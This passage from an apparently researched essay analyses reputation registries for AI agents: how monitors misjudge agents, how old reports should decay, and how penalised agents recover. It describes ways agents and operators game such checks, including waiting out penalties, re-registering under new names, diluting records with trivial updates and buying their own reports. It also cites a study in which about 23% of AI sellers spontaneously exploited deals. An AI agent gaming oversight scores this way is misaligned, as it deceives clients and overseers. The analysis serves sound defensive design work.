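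An agent registry should be careful about copying the rule that deletes unverified entries. A lender keeps records and will still exist next month, but a client agent may be created for one job and deleted an hour later, so it can't answer when the registry asks about its complaint. The operator of the agent it complained about could then erase a true complaint by disputing it after the client is gone. Complaints therefore need to include evidence when they are filed, or name an operator who can answer later.

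Appeals also help only those who use them. Suppose appeals against the monitor that penalises 45 dishonest jobs and 99.5 honest ones reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If everyone appeals, the share of penalties that are false falls from 69% to 20%. If half of each group appeals, it falls only to 56%. Few operators would spend time on a 3-cent complaint, so the registry should review serious penalties without waiting for a request.

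Prost's design does this by sending an account to a human examiner if an automatic check lowers its rank by at least ten percentage points. About 5% of honest accounts in the simulations reached this stage. If examiners clear 90% of them, as Prost assumes, about 0.5% of honest accounts receive a wrongful penalty. Honest accounts with unusual habits, such as fast reading or bursts of activity, went to examination 2.7 times as often as typical ones. An honest agent with an unusual work pattern, such as a service that works only at the end of each quarter, when companies publish their financial accounts, would probably also be examined more often.

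After a successful appeal, the corrected score has to reach the clients that saw the wrong one. Chard and colleagues found that a client with a stored copy of a score misses later changes, and they advise checking the score again before each use. A registry could also notify clients that recently read the wrong score. If the false penalty had spread to other agents in the same chain, the registry would need to restore their scores too.

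## How fast old reports should lose weight

An appeal deals with reports that were wrong from the start, but many accurate reports become misleading later because the agent has improved, got worse or changed hands. A registry can allow for this by giving older reports less weight. It must choose how quickly it reduces that weight, and the rate that best predicts how well an agent will do its next job may not be the one that gives its operator the most reason to do that job well.

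### Four ways to discount a report

| Method | Weight of an old report |
|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 0.5^(*t*/*h*) after *t* days |
| Fixed window | 1 for the first *T* days, then 0 |
| Decay per event | *λᵐ* after *m* newer reports, with *λ* between 0 and 1 |
| Decay toward the prior | 0.5^(*t*/*h*), while the prior keeps its full weight |

Here *h* is the half-life, the time after which a report counts half as much as a new one. With a half-life of 30 days, a report keeps a quarter of its weight after 60 days.

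Exponential decay in a plain weighted average doesn't change an idle agent's score, because all its reports lose weight at the same rate. The older extraction service would still stand at 97.1% years after its last job. A fixed window is easier to explain, but the score jumps when reports age out of it. If all ten complaints against the older service came from one bad afternoon, its operator can work out the day they will stop counting.

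Jøsang and Ismail's original Beta score reduced the weight of old reports each time a new one arrived. An agent can't improve its score by sitting idle, but it can by being busy. With *λ* at 0.99, 69 new reports halve the weight of everything before them. A service that answers ten requests a second could collect that many in seven seconds. An operator who wanted a complaint to count for less could also submit the 69 reports itself, for about 19 cents in fees on Base.

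Cairn, the rating service for agents, uses the last method. Old reports lose weight over time, but the imaginary good and bad reports that each Beta score starts with keep theirs, so an idle agent's score drifts back to 50%.

### A steady score or a quick one

Suppose a service gets ten reports a day and 97% of its tables are correct, until its operator switches to a cheaper model that gets only 60% right. A short half-life exposes the change sooner, but it also makes the score fluctuate more when the service's accuracy is steady. With *r* reports a day and a half-life of *h* days, an exponentially weighted average is about as steady as a plain average of 2.9*rh* reports.

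| Half-life | Typical random error before the switch | Time until the score falls below 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 3.2 points | 7 hours |
| 3 days | 1.8 points | 22 hours |
| 30 days | 0.6 points | 9 days |
| 90 days | 0.3 points | 27 days |

With a three-day half-life, this service's score would fall below 95% about one day in seven by chance, even if its operator never changed the model. Clients with a 95% threshold would then drop an agent that had done nothing wrong. With a 30-day half-life, that would hardly ever happen. But about 90 clients would buy from the worse model before the score fell below 90%, and 36 of them would get a wrong table.

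A fixed window makes this trade-off worse. An 8.7-day window gives the same random error as a three-day half-life, but the score takes 39 hours to fall below 90% instead of 22. The window gives last week's reports the same weight as this morning's, so new evidence takes longer to outweigh the old.

The best half-life depends on how fast agents change and how noisy the reports are. Hörner and Lambert (2018), in *Motivational Ratings*, give a formula for a worker whose ability drifts at random but tends to return to an average. The most accurate estimate discounts past results exponentially, at a rate

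*κ* = √(1 + *γ*²/*σ*²)

times as fast as ability returns to the average. Here *γ* measures the random changes in ability and *σ* the noise in the results. More reports mean less noise, so a busy agent should have a shorter half-life than a quiet one. A hundred times as many reports can justify a half-life up to ten times shorter. A registry that uses one half-life for every agent will therefore be too slow for some and too jumpy for others.

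### Nine idle days on Cairn

Chard and colleagues chose a half-life of three days for Cairn. After nine idle days, or three half-lives, 20 good reports count as 2.5. The Beta score is then 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, and the confidence is 2.5/5.5, or 0.45. Shrinking the score toward 0.5 gives a published score of 0.45 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.63. If the 20 reports were bad, the published score would instead rise toward 0.5 while the agent was idle.

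| Idle days | 20 good reports | 20 bad reports | Confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Never rated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The bad agent gains 27 points in nine days without doing any work, so its operator could wait out the penalty. This happened in Chard and colleagues' simulations when agents chose partners in proportion to their scores. An exposed cheat got little work while its bad reports faded. Then others began to hire it again, and their complaints exposed it a second time. A few clients get bad work in each cycle.

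An operator who doesn't want to wait can register a new name and get a score of 0.50 at once. The damaged record will never reach that score, so the new name looks better to a client that reads only the score. The confidence value is meant to prevent that mistake, and it keeps the new name out of Cairn's recommendations. But a client that looks up a particular agent gets both numbers and has to know how to use the confidence value.

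Fast decay also keeps scores low for honest agents with few customers. A service that gets one perfect report a day never rises much above 0.70 on Cairn, because its reports fade almost as fast as they arrive. It needs about five a day to stay at 0.90. A service that works only at the end of each quarter starts again from 0.50 every time. Three days may suit a web tool that thousands of agents call every hour and that can break overnight, but it is much too short for most services in an agent registry.

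### Payment records from 15 to 90 days

*Anduin*, the ranking based on x402 payments, uses a fixed window. The Circle researchers tried different window lengths. For each length, they measured how well the amplified rating predicted which new service each of the same 813 buyers would pay next.

| Window | Average number of candidates | Buyer's actual choice among them | Actual choice ranked first |
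|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 days | 261 | 70.5% | 12.9% |
| 30 days | 304 | 83.4% | 24.7% |
| 45 days | 337 | 87.2% | 21.2% |
| 60 days | 356 | 88.4% | 21.5% |
| 75 days | 368 | 89.7% | 23.0% |
| 90 days | 381 | 90.7% | 22.8% |

Fifteen days is clearly too short, because nearly 30% of buyers went on to choose a service that wasn't among the candidates. The researchers explain the peak at 30 days by saying that longer windows produce longer lists, so more candidates compete for first place. That doesn't explain why accuracy recovers between 45 and 75 days, when the lists are longer still. The difference between 30 and 90 days is about 15 buyers, so it may be chance. The researchers recommend anything from 30 to 90 days, which seems a fair reading of the results.

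A service can get worse long before its customers leave, so a window that predicts purchases well could still be too long to detect a bad update.

With a 90-day window, an attacker's payments to reach first place would also count for at most 90 days. A shorter window would force the attacker to pay more often, but it would also lower the honest services' totals that the attacker has to beat. The researchers calculated attack costs only for a 90-day window, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

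### Why a long good record stops motivating

So far, the only reason to forget old reports has been that agents change. Economists have found another, which applies even to an agent that never changes. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) models a long-lived seller who deals with a series of one-time clients. In the main example, if a client trusts the seller, the seller earns 2 for careful work and 3 for careless work. If the client is wary, the seller earns 0 for careful work and 1 for careless work. Clients never see the work, only a noisy public signal of it, and they think the seller might be a type that is always careful.

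Earlier work had shown that a patient seller can use this belief to earn an expected average of almost 2 per round. Cripps and colleagues proved that the belief can't last, because a seller who is really out for profit will almost certainly reveal that motive eventually.

The reason is that a firm opinion is hard to change. Suppose a careful service gets a complaint on 5% of jobs and a careless one on 20%. If a client thinks the service is equally likely to be either, one complaint raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to 80%. If the client starts out 99.9% sure that the service is careful, the same complaint raises that chance only from 0.1% to 0.4%. A service with an excellent record can therefore cut corners now and then with almost no damage to its reputation. It does so repeatedly, and the complaints eventually reveal what it is doing. With perfect monitoring this wouldn't happen,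 because a single careless job would expose the service.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty, such as random changes in the seller's type. Agents change type often, because operators replace models and sell identities. A score that gives old reports less weight has a similar effect, because clients never collect enough evidence to stop caring about the next report.

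*Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) found that a coarse rating can do the same. In its model, a central system sees all past reports, but buyers see only the rating it announces each period from a limited set. Hörner and Lambert describe the result as showing that such a system can keep the seller's payoff, after any history, close to what it would earn if it could bind itself to good conduct. This requires buyers to think the seller might be a type committed to good conduct. Ekmekci shows that without that possibility, hiding information can't improve on full records.

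Very short records cause a different problem. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) studied a market where clients see only the last few periods. An opportunistic seller builds up trust, exploits it, and starts again once the bad entry has dropped out of view. Some clients know the seller is opportunistic but deal with it anyway, because it still has a reason to behave while its reputation is growing. Their business raises its reputation further, and the seller then exploits a later client who knows less.

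Long records can also distort honest work. A mechanic who fears looking like a cheat may recommend a cheap tune-up for a car that needs a new engine. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that, for this kind of expert, simple ratings with a limited memory do better than either a full history or none. A checking service for agents might similarly approve doubtful tables to protect its score if clients resent being told that their figures are wrong.

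### A rating designed to motivate

Hörner and Lambert work out which rating makes a seller try hardest. In their model, results are the sum of ability, effort and noise. Clients see only the rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth, so the seller makes an effort today to earn more later.

The rating has to inform clients and motivate sellers, and these goals conflict. Clients respond to the rating only if it is good evidence of ability, which requires the accurate decay rate *κ*. But a seller's effort also has to affect the rating at a time the seller cares about. A patient seller works harder if one good job counts for a long time, while an impatient one needs a rating that reacts at once.

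In this example, a service's lead over the average tends to halve every 30 days, and the most accurate estimate of its ability has a half-life of 7.5 days. Its operator values income 120 days away half as much as income today, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Hörner and Lambert's formulas give the following levels of effort, where 1 is the efficient level.

| Rating | Effort |
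|---|---:|
| Best fixed window | 0.67 |
| Most accurate estimate (half-life of 7.5 days) | 0.71 |
| Best single half-life (15 days) | 0.74 |
| Best rating of any kind | 0.79 |

The best rating adds a second, slower exponential to the accurate estimate. This slow component has a half-life of 120 days and starts at a fourteenth of the weight. A fixed window does worst here, and Hörner and Lambert prove that the best single half-life beats every window in their model. For some less patient sellers, the slow component should be negative, so that good work raises the rating now and lowers it later. Hörner and Lambert compare this to firms that judge managers against the previous year's results.

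These gains depend on keeping past ratings secret. Hörner and Lambert find that if clients can see past ratings and the rater has only one kind of evidence, the best rating is the most accurate one. ERC-8004 publishes every report, so anyone can undo a different weighting and calculate the accurate estimate. A private marketplace could use the slow component, but the improvement in this example is only about 12%. The model also leaves out fake reports and sellers who take the money and disappear.

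### What credit records suggest

Lenders have dealt with old bad reports for much longer than agents have. Privacy laws and credit rules often require credit bureaus to erase records of defaults after some years, and economists disagree about whether this helps.

Vercammen (1995) argued that a shorter credit history can keep borrowers careful, because one more repayment changes little once a long history has settled a lender's view. Elul and Gottardi (2015) argued for forgetting defaults but remembering successful repayments forever. In contrast, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, concluded that bad records should last and good ones should disappear quickly in markets where the average seller is low quality.

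Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose 40% of services are good, and each has one chance a day to sell a table. Every 100 days on average, a service's quality is redrawn at random, with the same 40% chance of being good. A good table is worth twice what it costs to produce, and a bad one is worth nothing. A table from a random service is worth only 80% of its cost on average, so nobody buys from a service they know nothing about.

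Permanent records eventually shut every service out of this market. Every good service goes bad sooner or later and gets a bad report. Clients know that it may have recovered since, but the chance that it is good again never rises above the 40% chance that a stranger is good, so they never buy from it again. Without buyers, it cannot show that it has improved.

Erasing bad reports lets these services back in. They join the other services with no visible record, and clients will buy from that group as long as enough of its members are good. In this example, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas imply that the market does best if bad reports last 22 days. When the report disappears, the service has only an 8% chance of being good again. Its next client will probably lose money, but that client's report is useful to everyone else.

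Good reports must expire within three days. If they lasted longer, too many good services would have a visible record, and the services without one would, as a group, no longer be worth buying from. The effect is strong because a good service keeps selling and renewing its record, while a bad one waits 22 days for its record to clear.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that Elul and Gottardi's policy would make the market in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model collapse. Elul and Gottardi focus on how hard borrowers try, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo focus mainly on whether anyone gives an unknown seller the chance to prove itself. If unknown sellers are worth trading with on average, trade survives under a wide range of policies and the argument for erasing good reports no longer holds.

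Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite studies by Musto, by Bos and Nakamura, and by Liberman and colleagues, which found that removing bankruptcy flags or changing how long records last significantly affected the availability of credit. Lenders had evidently been using the old entries. A law requiring the deletion of old records could not work well on a public blockchain, because anyone can keep a copy of a report and sell access to it.

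### Good reports, bad reports and updates

Agent registries resemble Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's poor market, since most registered agents have no working service to sell. But a trial extraction costs 3 cents, so a registry can help newcomers by paying for trials rather than by erasing good reports and losing the evidence.

Reports about quality should therefore fade at the same speed whether they are good or bad, or the score will be distorted. If bad reports last three times as long as good ones, a service that gets 97% of its tables right will score 91.5%, and one that gets 90% right will score 75%. Clients could learn to correct for this, but the extra work would not benefit them.

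Fraud is different because it depends mostly on the operator, and operators change less often than software. In the example with 100 days between changes, bad reports should last 22 days. With 1,000 days between changes, the same formulas give about 70 days. A fraud that the registry has checked should therefore stay on the operator's record much longer than a misread table stays on the agent's. It should still fade eventually, because some findings of fraud will be wrong, but it should fade with time rather than as newer reports arrive, because those are cheap to buy. An accusation that nobody has checked shouldn't last as long, or a slanderer could do more harm for the same 3 cents.

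An update should reduce the weight of an agent's old quality reports once, without shortening the half-life of its reports from then on. These cuts still add up when updates are frequent. If each update cuts old reports to a tenth of their weight, an agent that updates every week has an effective half-life of about two days. The size of the cut should depend on how much the agent's results change, which a registry can measure by running the agent on the same test documents before and after the update.

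An operator who dilutes a bad record with trivial updates is much like the seller in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), who can erase its own records at a low cost. Honest sellers can then prove themselves only by building a long good record, and this takes so long that the seller loses almost all the benefit of a good reputation. This holds no matter how patient the seller is or how rare opportunists are, as long as sellers stay in the market long enough. This is another reason to publish whichever score is lower, the one with the cut or the one without it.

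To catch unannounced updates, the registry can watch for a sudden change in results. If a service normally gets 97% of its tables right, the chance that it would fail on 8 or more of its next 20 through bad luck alone is less than one in ten million. After a change like that, the registry could discount the older reports at once, and it could keep a long half-life the rest of the time. It should count only failures it has checked, because otherwise a rival could trigger the discount with eight false complaints.

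## Recovery: how a penalised agent earns its score back

Bad reports about an agent lose weight over time, even if the agent has been idle and its operator has fixed nothing. An agent that has improved needs a faster way to regain its score, and its clients need evidence of the improvement. The agent can provide this by doing good work, serving a probation, passing an audit or showing that its operator has repaired the fault. How convincing each of these is depends on what went wrong.

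### What each route back proves

A registry can count good work by the number of jobs or by their value. Counting by number suits an agent that made honest mistakes, because twenty correctly extracted tables are evidence about the next one, whatever the clients paid. It works poorly after fraud. If a service cheated on a $3,000 contract, twenty honest extractions at 3 cents each show only that its operator is honest when 3 cents is at stake. If the registry requires honest work worth as much as the fraud, the service has to deliver 100,000 extractions.

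*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Language models may come up with this tactic themselves. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), about 23% of the AI sellers showed an intention to exploit differences in value between deals without being told to. Counting the value of completed work instead of the number of tasks slows this tactic, but neither count means much if the operator buys the work from itself.

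Probation limits what a penalised agent may do and adds extra checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents with little trust. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent may qualify for small trades in a few easily sold assets but remain barred from borrowing, trading derivatives or transferring funds. An operator who knows that every job is checked has little to gain by cheating, so good results during probation are weaker evidence of how the agent behaves unsupervised. Making the checks rarer and less predictable as probation goes on would make later good results better evidence.

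An audit measures ability directly. Suppose the registry sends a service 100 documents with known answers and allows five errors. A service that gets 97% of its tables right has a 92% chance of passing, and one that gets 90% right has a 6% chance. The registry has to limit retakes, though, because the weaker service has about an even chance of passing at least once in 12 attempts. A pass is also no evidence of honesty if the operator can recognise the test.

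A verified repair is the best evidence when the fault is known. If a service dropped minus signs, its operator can name the bug and fix it, and the registry can rerun the failed jobs. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that any change to the system behind an agent should cancel the earlier evidence and force a new validation. The operator would then lose the agent's old successes along with its old failures. The registry would also have grounds to discount a bad record after an update. Without that validation it should refuse to do so, because trivial updates are so easy to make. But a service that invented figures on purpose has no bug to repair, so only its later conduct can count in its favour.

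Some designs also require a person's consent. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent automatically loses autonomy in a skill when its work gets worse, but regains it only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. Sharma and colleagues require a telephone company's approval before a restricted tool can make changes again. If a tool has lost all access, the root cause must also be addressed, and the tool then regains access one step at a time. However, a restricted tool can only read data, so its good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence of what changes it would make. Human approval makes sense for equipment that serves thousands of phones, but few people would review a service that sells 3-cent extractions.

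### Someone has to hire the penalised agent

A penalised agent needs clients to use most of these routes, and the Cairn simulations showed that a strict cut-off can leave it with none. Some work must therefore go to agents that look worse than the alternatives.

DART (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) is a system that divides tasks among cooperating agents. It gives each agent a suitability score based on its skills, reputation and workload, and the agent's chance of getting a task is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Reputation can change the score by at most 1, so an agent with no reputation left still gets at least 37% as much work as an equally skilled and equally busy agent with a perfect one. This is generous to honest agents that had bad luck, but it gives known cheats far too much work, so DART has to remove them by a separate rule.

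Choosing agents with probability directly proportional to their reputation scores is stricter. An agent at 0.72, in a market with nine others at 0.90, gets about one job in 12. The clients who are assigned this agent bear the risk of poor work, so its jobs should be ones where a failure does little harm and is easy to spot. A client could also send the same document to a second service and compare the results.

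### Fast to fall, slow to rise

How much work an agent needs depends on how the registry updates the score. Many proposals make scores fall faster than they rise. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, gives a simple version for vehicles that warn one another about road hazards. Let *L* be a score between 0 and 1. Each failure multiplies it by 1 − *b*, and each success closes a share *g* of the gap between the score and 1:

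after a failure, *L* becomes (1 − *b*)*L*;

after a success, *L* becomes *L* + *g*(1 − *L*).

With *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.05, one failure lowers an agent's score from 0.90 to 0.72. This widens the gap between the score and 1 from 0.10 to 0.28, and each success then shrinks the gap by 5%. The agent needs 21 successes to get back to 0.90, because 21 is the smallest *n* for which 0.28 × 0.95*ⁿ* is no more than 0.10.

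In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's system, the penalty for a false report (*b*) and the reward for a correct one (*g*) both rise with the importance of the event, but the penalty rises faster. A vehicle with a score of 0.80 that sends one false report about a serious hazard drops to 0.27. It then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events, or nine about serious ones, to return to 0.80. An agent registry could similarly scale penalties and rewards with the price of a job.

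#### What monitor errors do to honest agents

Now suppose the registry wrongly penalises an honest agent in a share *e* of its jobs. In the other jobs its score rises by *g*(1 − *L*), and in these it falls by *bL*. The two balance on average when

*L* = *g*(1 − *e*) / [*g*(1 − *e*) + *be*].

The table shows where an agent that never fails settles if *g* is 0.05.

| Jobs wrongly penalised | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 |
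|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The loss is permanent because new false penalties arrive before the agent has recovered from the old ones. With *b* at 0.2 and a 10% error rate, the agent receives a false penalty every 10 jobs on average but needs about 20 jobs to recover fully.

A client that requires a score of 0.90 makes this worse. When *b* is 0.2, any failure leaves the score at 0.80 or lower, and the agent then needs at least 14 successes to return to 0.90. Even if other clients keep hiring it, an honest agent scores below 0.90 at least a quarter of the time if its error rate is 2%, and at least 77% of the time if it is 10%.

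Monitors also make more mistakes on some kinds of work than on others. If a monitor misjudges 2% of clean documents and 10% of scanned ones, a flawless service that accepts only clean documents settles at a score of 0.92, while an equally flawless one that specialises in scans settles at 0.69. Operators would soon learn to refuse scans. A registry with a harsh rule therefore needs either a very accurate monitor or a separate baseline for each kind of work.

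Abasıkeleş-Turgut reduces the problem by making the penalty smaller when either vehicle was far from the hazard and might have misperceived it. A registry could likewise scale *b* by the monitor's confidence level. In simulations with up to a quarter of the vehicles attacking, the system removed between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% for the Beta score. Removal is final in this design, so only vehicles that stay above the removal threshold can slowly regain their score.

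### How six AI models regained trust in a partner

A registry can restore an agent's score, but clients also have their own memories of the agent. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested how AI models treat a partner that has let them down. Four agents play a survival game in which each knows one arithmetic puzzle. They escape if one of them volunteers a password made up of all four answers. The agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself.

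In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a random agent, so endless checking is dangerous too. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that specified the games in which it would answer wrongly. Chen measured trust by how much less often a model spent resources to check its partners when it remembered earlier games than when it did not. This is better evidence than asking a model whether it trusts D, because a player that skips a check risks dying in the game.

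| Average checks per game | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%, mostly within a few games. GPT-5.4-mini cut them less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut them at all.

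A single failure in the first game had lasting effects on some models. Over the next ten games, in which D was always right, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked much more than with a partner that had never failed, though still less than with no memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no history with D. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms, but Sonnet's average number of checks was practically the same with and without the early failure.

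The models could also lose trust they had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks per game rose from 1.33 to 2.51, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After D's early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the whole team. In a market, spreading checks this way would penalise honest services for another service's failure.

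#### Failures close together and far apart

Chen then kept the number of failures at two and varied their timing. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in the first and fifth games. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models carry forward a short account of their partner, and that two failures in a row are more easily summed up as "D is unreliable" than two spaced apart.

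The total number of checks was nearly the same in both cases, so the effect is on who gets checked. The effect was less clear for Opus when the two adjacent failures came in games four and five. D then received 27% of the checks, although that average includes the three games before the first failure.

The asymmetric rule treats timing differently. With *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.05, two failures in a row take an agent from 0.90 to 0.58, and it needs 29 successes to return. If it recovers fully between the failures, it never falls below 0.72 but needs 42 successes in total. Over the long run, a registry using this rule would therefore penalise scattered failures more heavily, while clients like Sonnet would penalise clustered ones more heavily. An outage produces clustered failures, so clients may remain wary of a service after the registry has excused it.

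Models that checked too much also did worse themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, earned the fewest coins in every version of the game, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1, which checked the least of the larger models after failures, earned the most in every version.

The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five with a reliable partner. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and D couldn't respond to how the others treated it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the differences between these six may no longer matter. The method is probably more useful than the ranking, because an operator could use it to test how a client agent treats a service that has recovered.

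### Trust ceilings and quarantines

Some designs limit how far an agent can recover. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model companies that cooperate and compete at the same time. They track current trust separately from *R*, the damage to a partner's reputation. Good conduct closes up to 10% of the gap to full trust each period, but they multiply that share by 1 − *R*, a factor they call a trust ceiling.

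Despite the name, this slows recovery but doesn't cap it. With their typical values, a severe violation raises *R* to 0.6, and the damage then fades by 3% per period. Halving the gap to full trust takes at least 14 periods, compared with seven for a partner with no damage. In their simulations of 78,125 combinations of settings, median trust after 35 periods of good conduct was 111% of its level before the violation. Their only other evidence is one case, the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan, where the model matched 49 of the 60 points they checked.

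DART (Kumal and colleagues) comes closer to capping how far an agent's score can recover. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the agent's failure rate over its entire history, so an agent with ten failures in 100 tasks must complete another 100 without failure to halve the penalty.

A registry can even make recovery impossible by accident. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compares two ways of combining conflicting evidence from witnesses. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, so once a vehicle is rated as certainly risky, no amount of good evidence can change that. Yager's rule treats conflict as uncertainty, so one good report is enough to make that rating uncertain again.

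Quarantine stops an agent from working, either temporarily or permanently. DART removes an agent permanently if its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. In a simulation with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, this rule caught all three and removed no honest agent. In separate simulations, a stricter threshold of 0.35 caught cheating agents sooner but removed 13.2% of honest agents, which would be unable to return without a recovery process.

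The quarantine in MiniRep, the system for debating agents, lasts only three tasks. The countdown continues even if the agent submits answers that the system can't read, so an agent can wait out the quarantine without doing any useful work. But its record of suspicious behaviour remains, and its influence recovers only after it makes enough proposals that raise no alarm. Combining a short quarantine with a slower recovery seems sensible, since the quarantine protects others immediately and the agent still has to earn its influence back.

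Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule with six levels of authority. A sharp drop in an agent's condition lowers its level at once, while each step up takes three good readings in a row. Across 100 artificial histories, agents regained their original level after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 under a rule that was equally slow to lower and raise levels. But more of the increases in authority came while trust was still below 0.60. The first rule also reacted in only four of the 100 histories when the same deterioration was spread over five to 20 intervals.

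None of the figures for these ceilings and quarantines comes from a live agent market. Chen observed real models, but in a game, and the carmakers' alliance involved people who had known one another for years. The simulations are useful for exposing flaws in a rule, such as the failure to catch the slow declines, but they can't show how many penalised agents in a registry deserve a second chance.

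### Full recovery or a permanent mark

A permanent mark helps clients avoid operators that might cheat again, and it benefits competitors that nobody has caught. But honest agents can also be marked by mistake. Even if a penalty requires two independent checks to fail, about 63% of honest agents would have a mark after 10,000 jobs at the error rates used earlier. By then the mark would mostly reflect how many jobs an agent had done.

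Operators have a reason to abandon a damaged name and start again once that name is worth less than a new one. If newcomers start at 0.50 and clients require 0.90, a newcomer needs 32 successes in a row to qualify.

| Failures in a row, starting from 0.90 | Score afterwards | Successes needed to return to 0.90 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.72 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 33 |

If agents can recover fully and registration is free, changing names becomes the faster way back to 0.90 only after the third failure. If the registry caps any penalised agent's score at 0.85, the old name can never get back to 0.90, so its operator has reason to change names after the first failure. Honest operators who were falsely penalised have the same incentive, and those who keep their names stay capped permanently. A permanent penalty therefore works only if it applies to an operator who can't easily get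 another identity.

Full recovery helps honest and reformed agents, but it can also let an operator commit fraud and lose little by it. If 21 honest extractions restore its score, the operator has to sell only 63 cents' worth of work, and its clients pay it for that work.

Escalating penalties are a compromise, because an agent recovers quickly from one offence but more slowly from each repeat. Suppose *b* is 0.2 for a first proven offence, 0.4 for a second and 0.8 for a third. Returning to 0.90 then takes 21, 30 and 42 successes respectively. A newcomer needs only 32 to reach that score, so after a third offence the agent would recover faster under a new name. The third penalty therefore also requires a fee for new names or a link to the operator.

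*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found some support for escalating penalties in three simulated environments where language-model agents competed and could report one another. Decisions based on single reports couldn't separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. Scoring each agent's reliability over time worked better, and heavier penalties for repeated false reports improved results further. The best mechanism removed half as many good agents as a rule that removed every reported agent, and the same share of bad ones.

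Escalating sanctions are hard to test. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, includes them, but no agent received the more severe ones in any 500-round simulation. Misbehaving agents lost their influence through falling reputation scores before they had committed enough violations to trigger those sanctions. The sanctions might still deter an operator who knows about them, but the simulations couldn't show that.

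A registry can have separate recovery rules for poor work and fraud. An agent's quality score can recover fully once the agent passes an audit or does enough good work. A proven fraud can stop affecting the operator's score after a time but remain visible, with its date and the result of any appeal. A client with a $3,000 contract can then look up a fraud from two years ago, while one that needs a 3-cent extraction can ignore it.

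## How operators exploit a good or recovering record, and what stakes change

When an agent regains its score, its clients return, and its operator can take their money instead of earning a fee on it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*.

### Keeping a good record or cashing it in

The model describes an agent's record by its score, *F*, and its depth, *M*, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. A higher score brings in more business, especially if the record behind it is deep. Gatta and colleagues set *v* = √(*F* × *M*) in their numerical tests. An agent with a score of 0.81 then gets 45% of the maximum volume if its depth is 0.25, and 90% if its depth is 1.

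In each period, the operator either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee, *f*, on each unit of volume. An honest operator also chooses how much to spend on quality, which raises its score later. An operator that steals takes a share *θ* of the volume immediately, then pays a re-entry cost, *r*, and continues with a damaged record or a new name.

A better record makes both cheating and staying honest more profitable. Suppose an operator can take half the volume, earns a 5% fee and pays 0.1 to re-enter. For simplicity, also suppose that records change so slowly that an honest agent's volume stays the same and an agent that starts again gets almost no business. The table compares the proceeds of cheating with the value of all present and future fees.

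| Volume | Taking the money | Honest work, discount factor 0.8 | Honest work, discount factor 0.95 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

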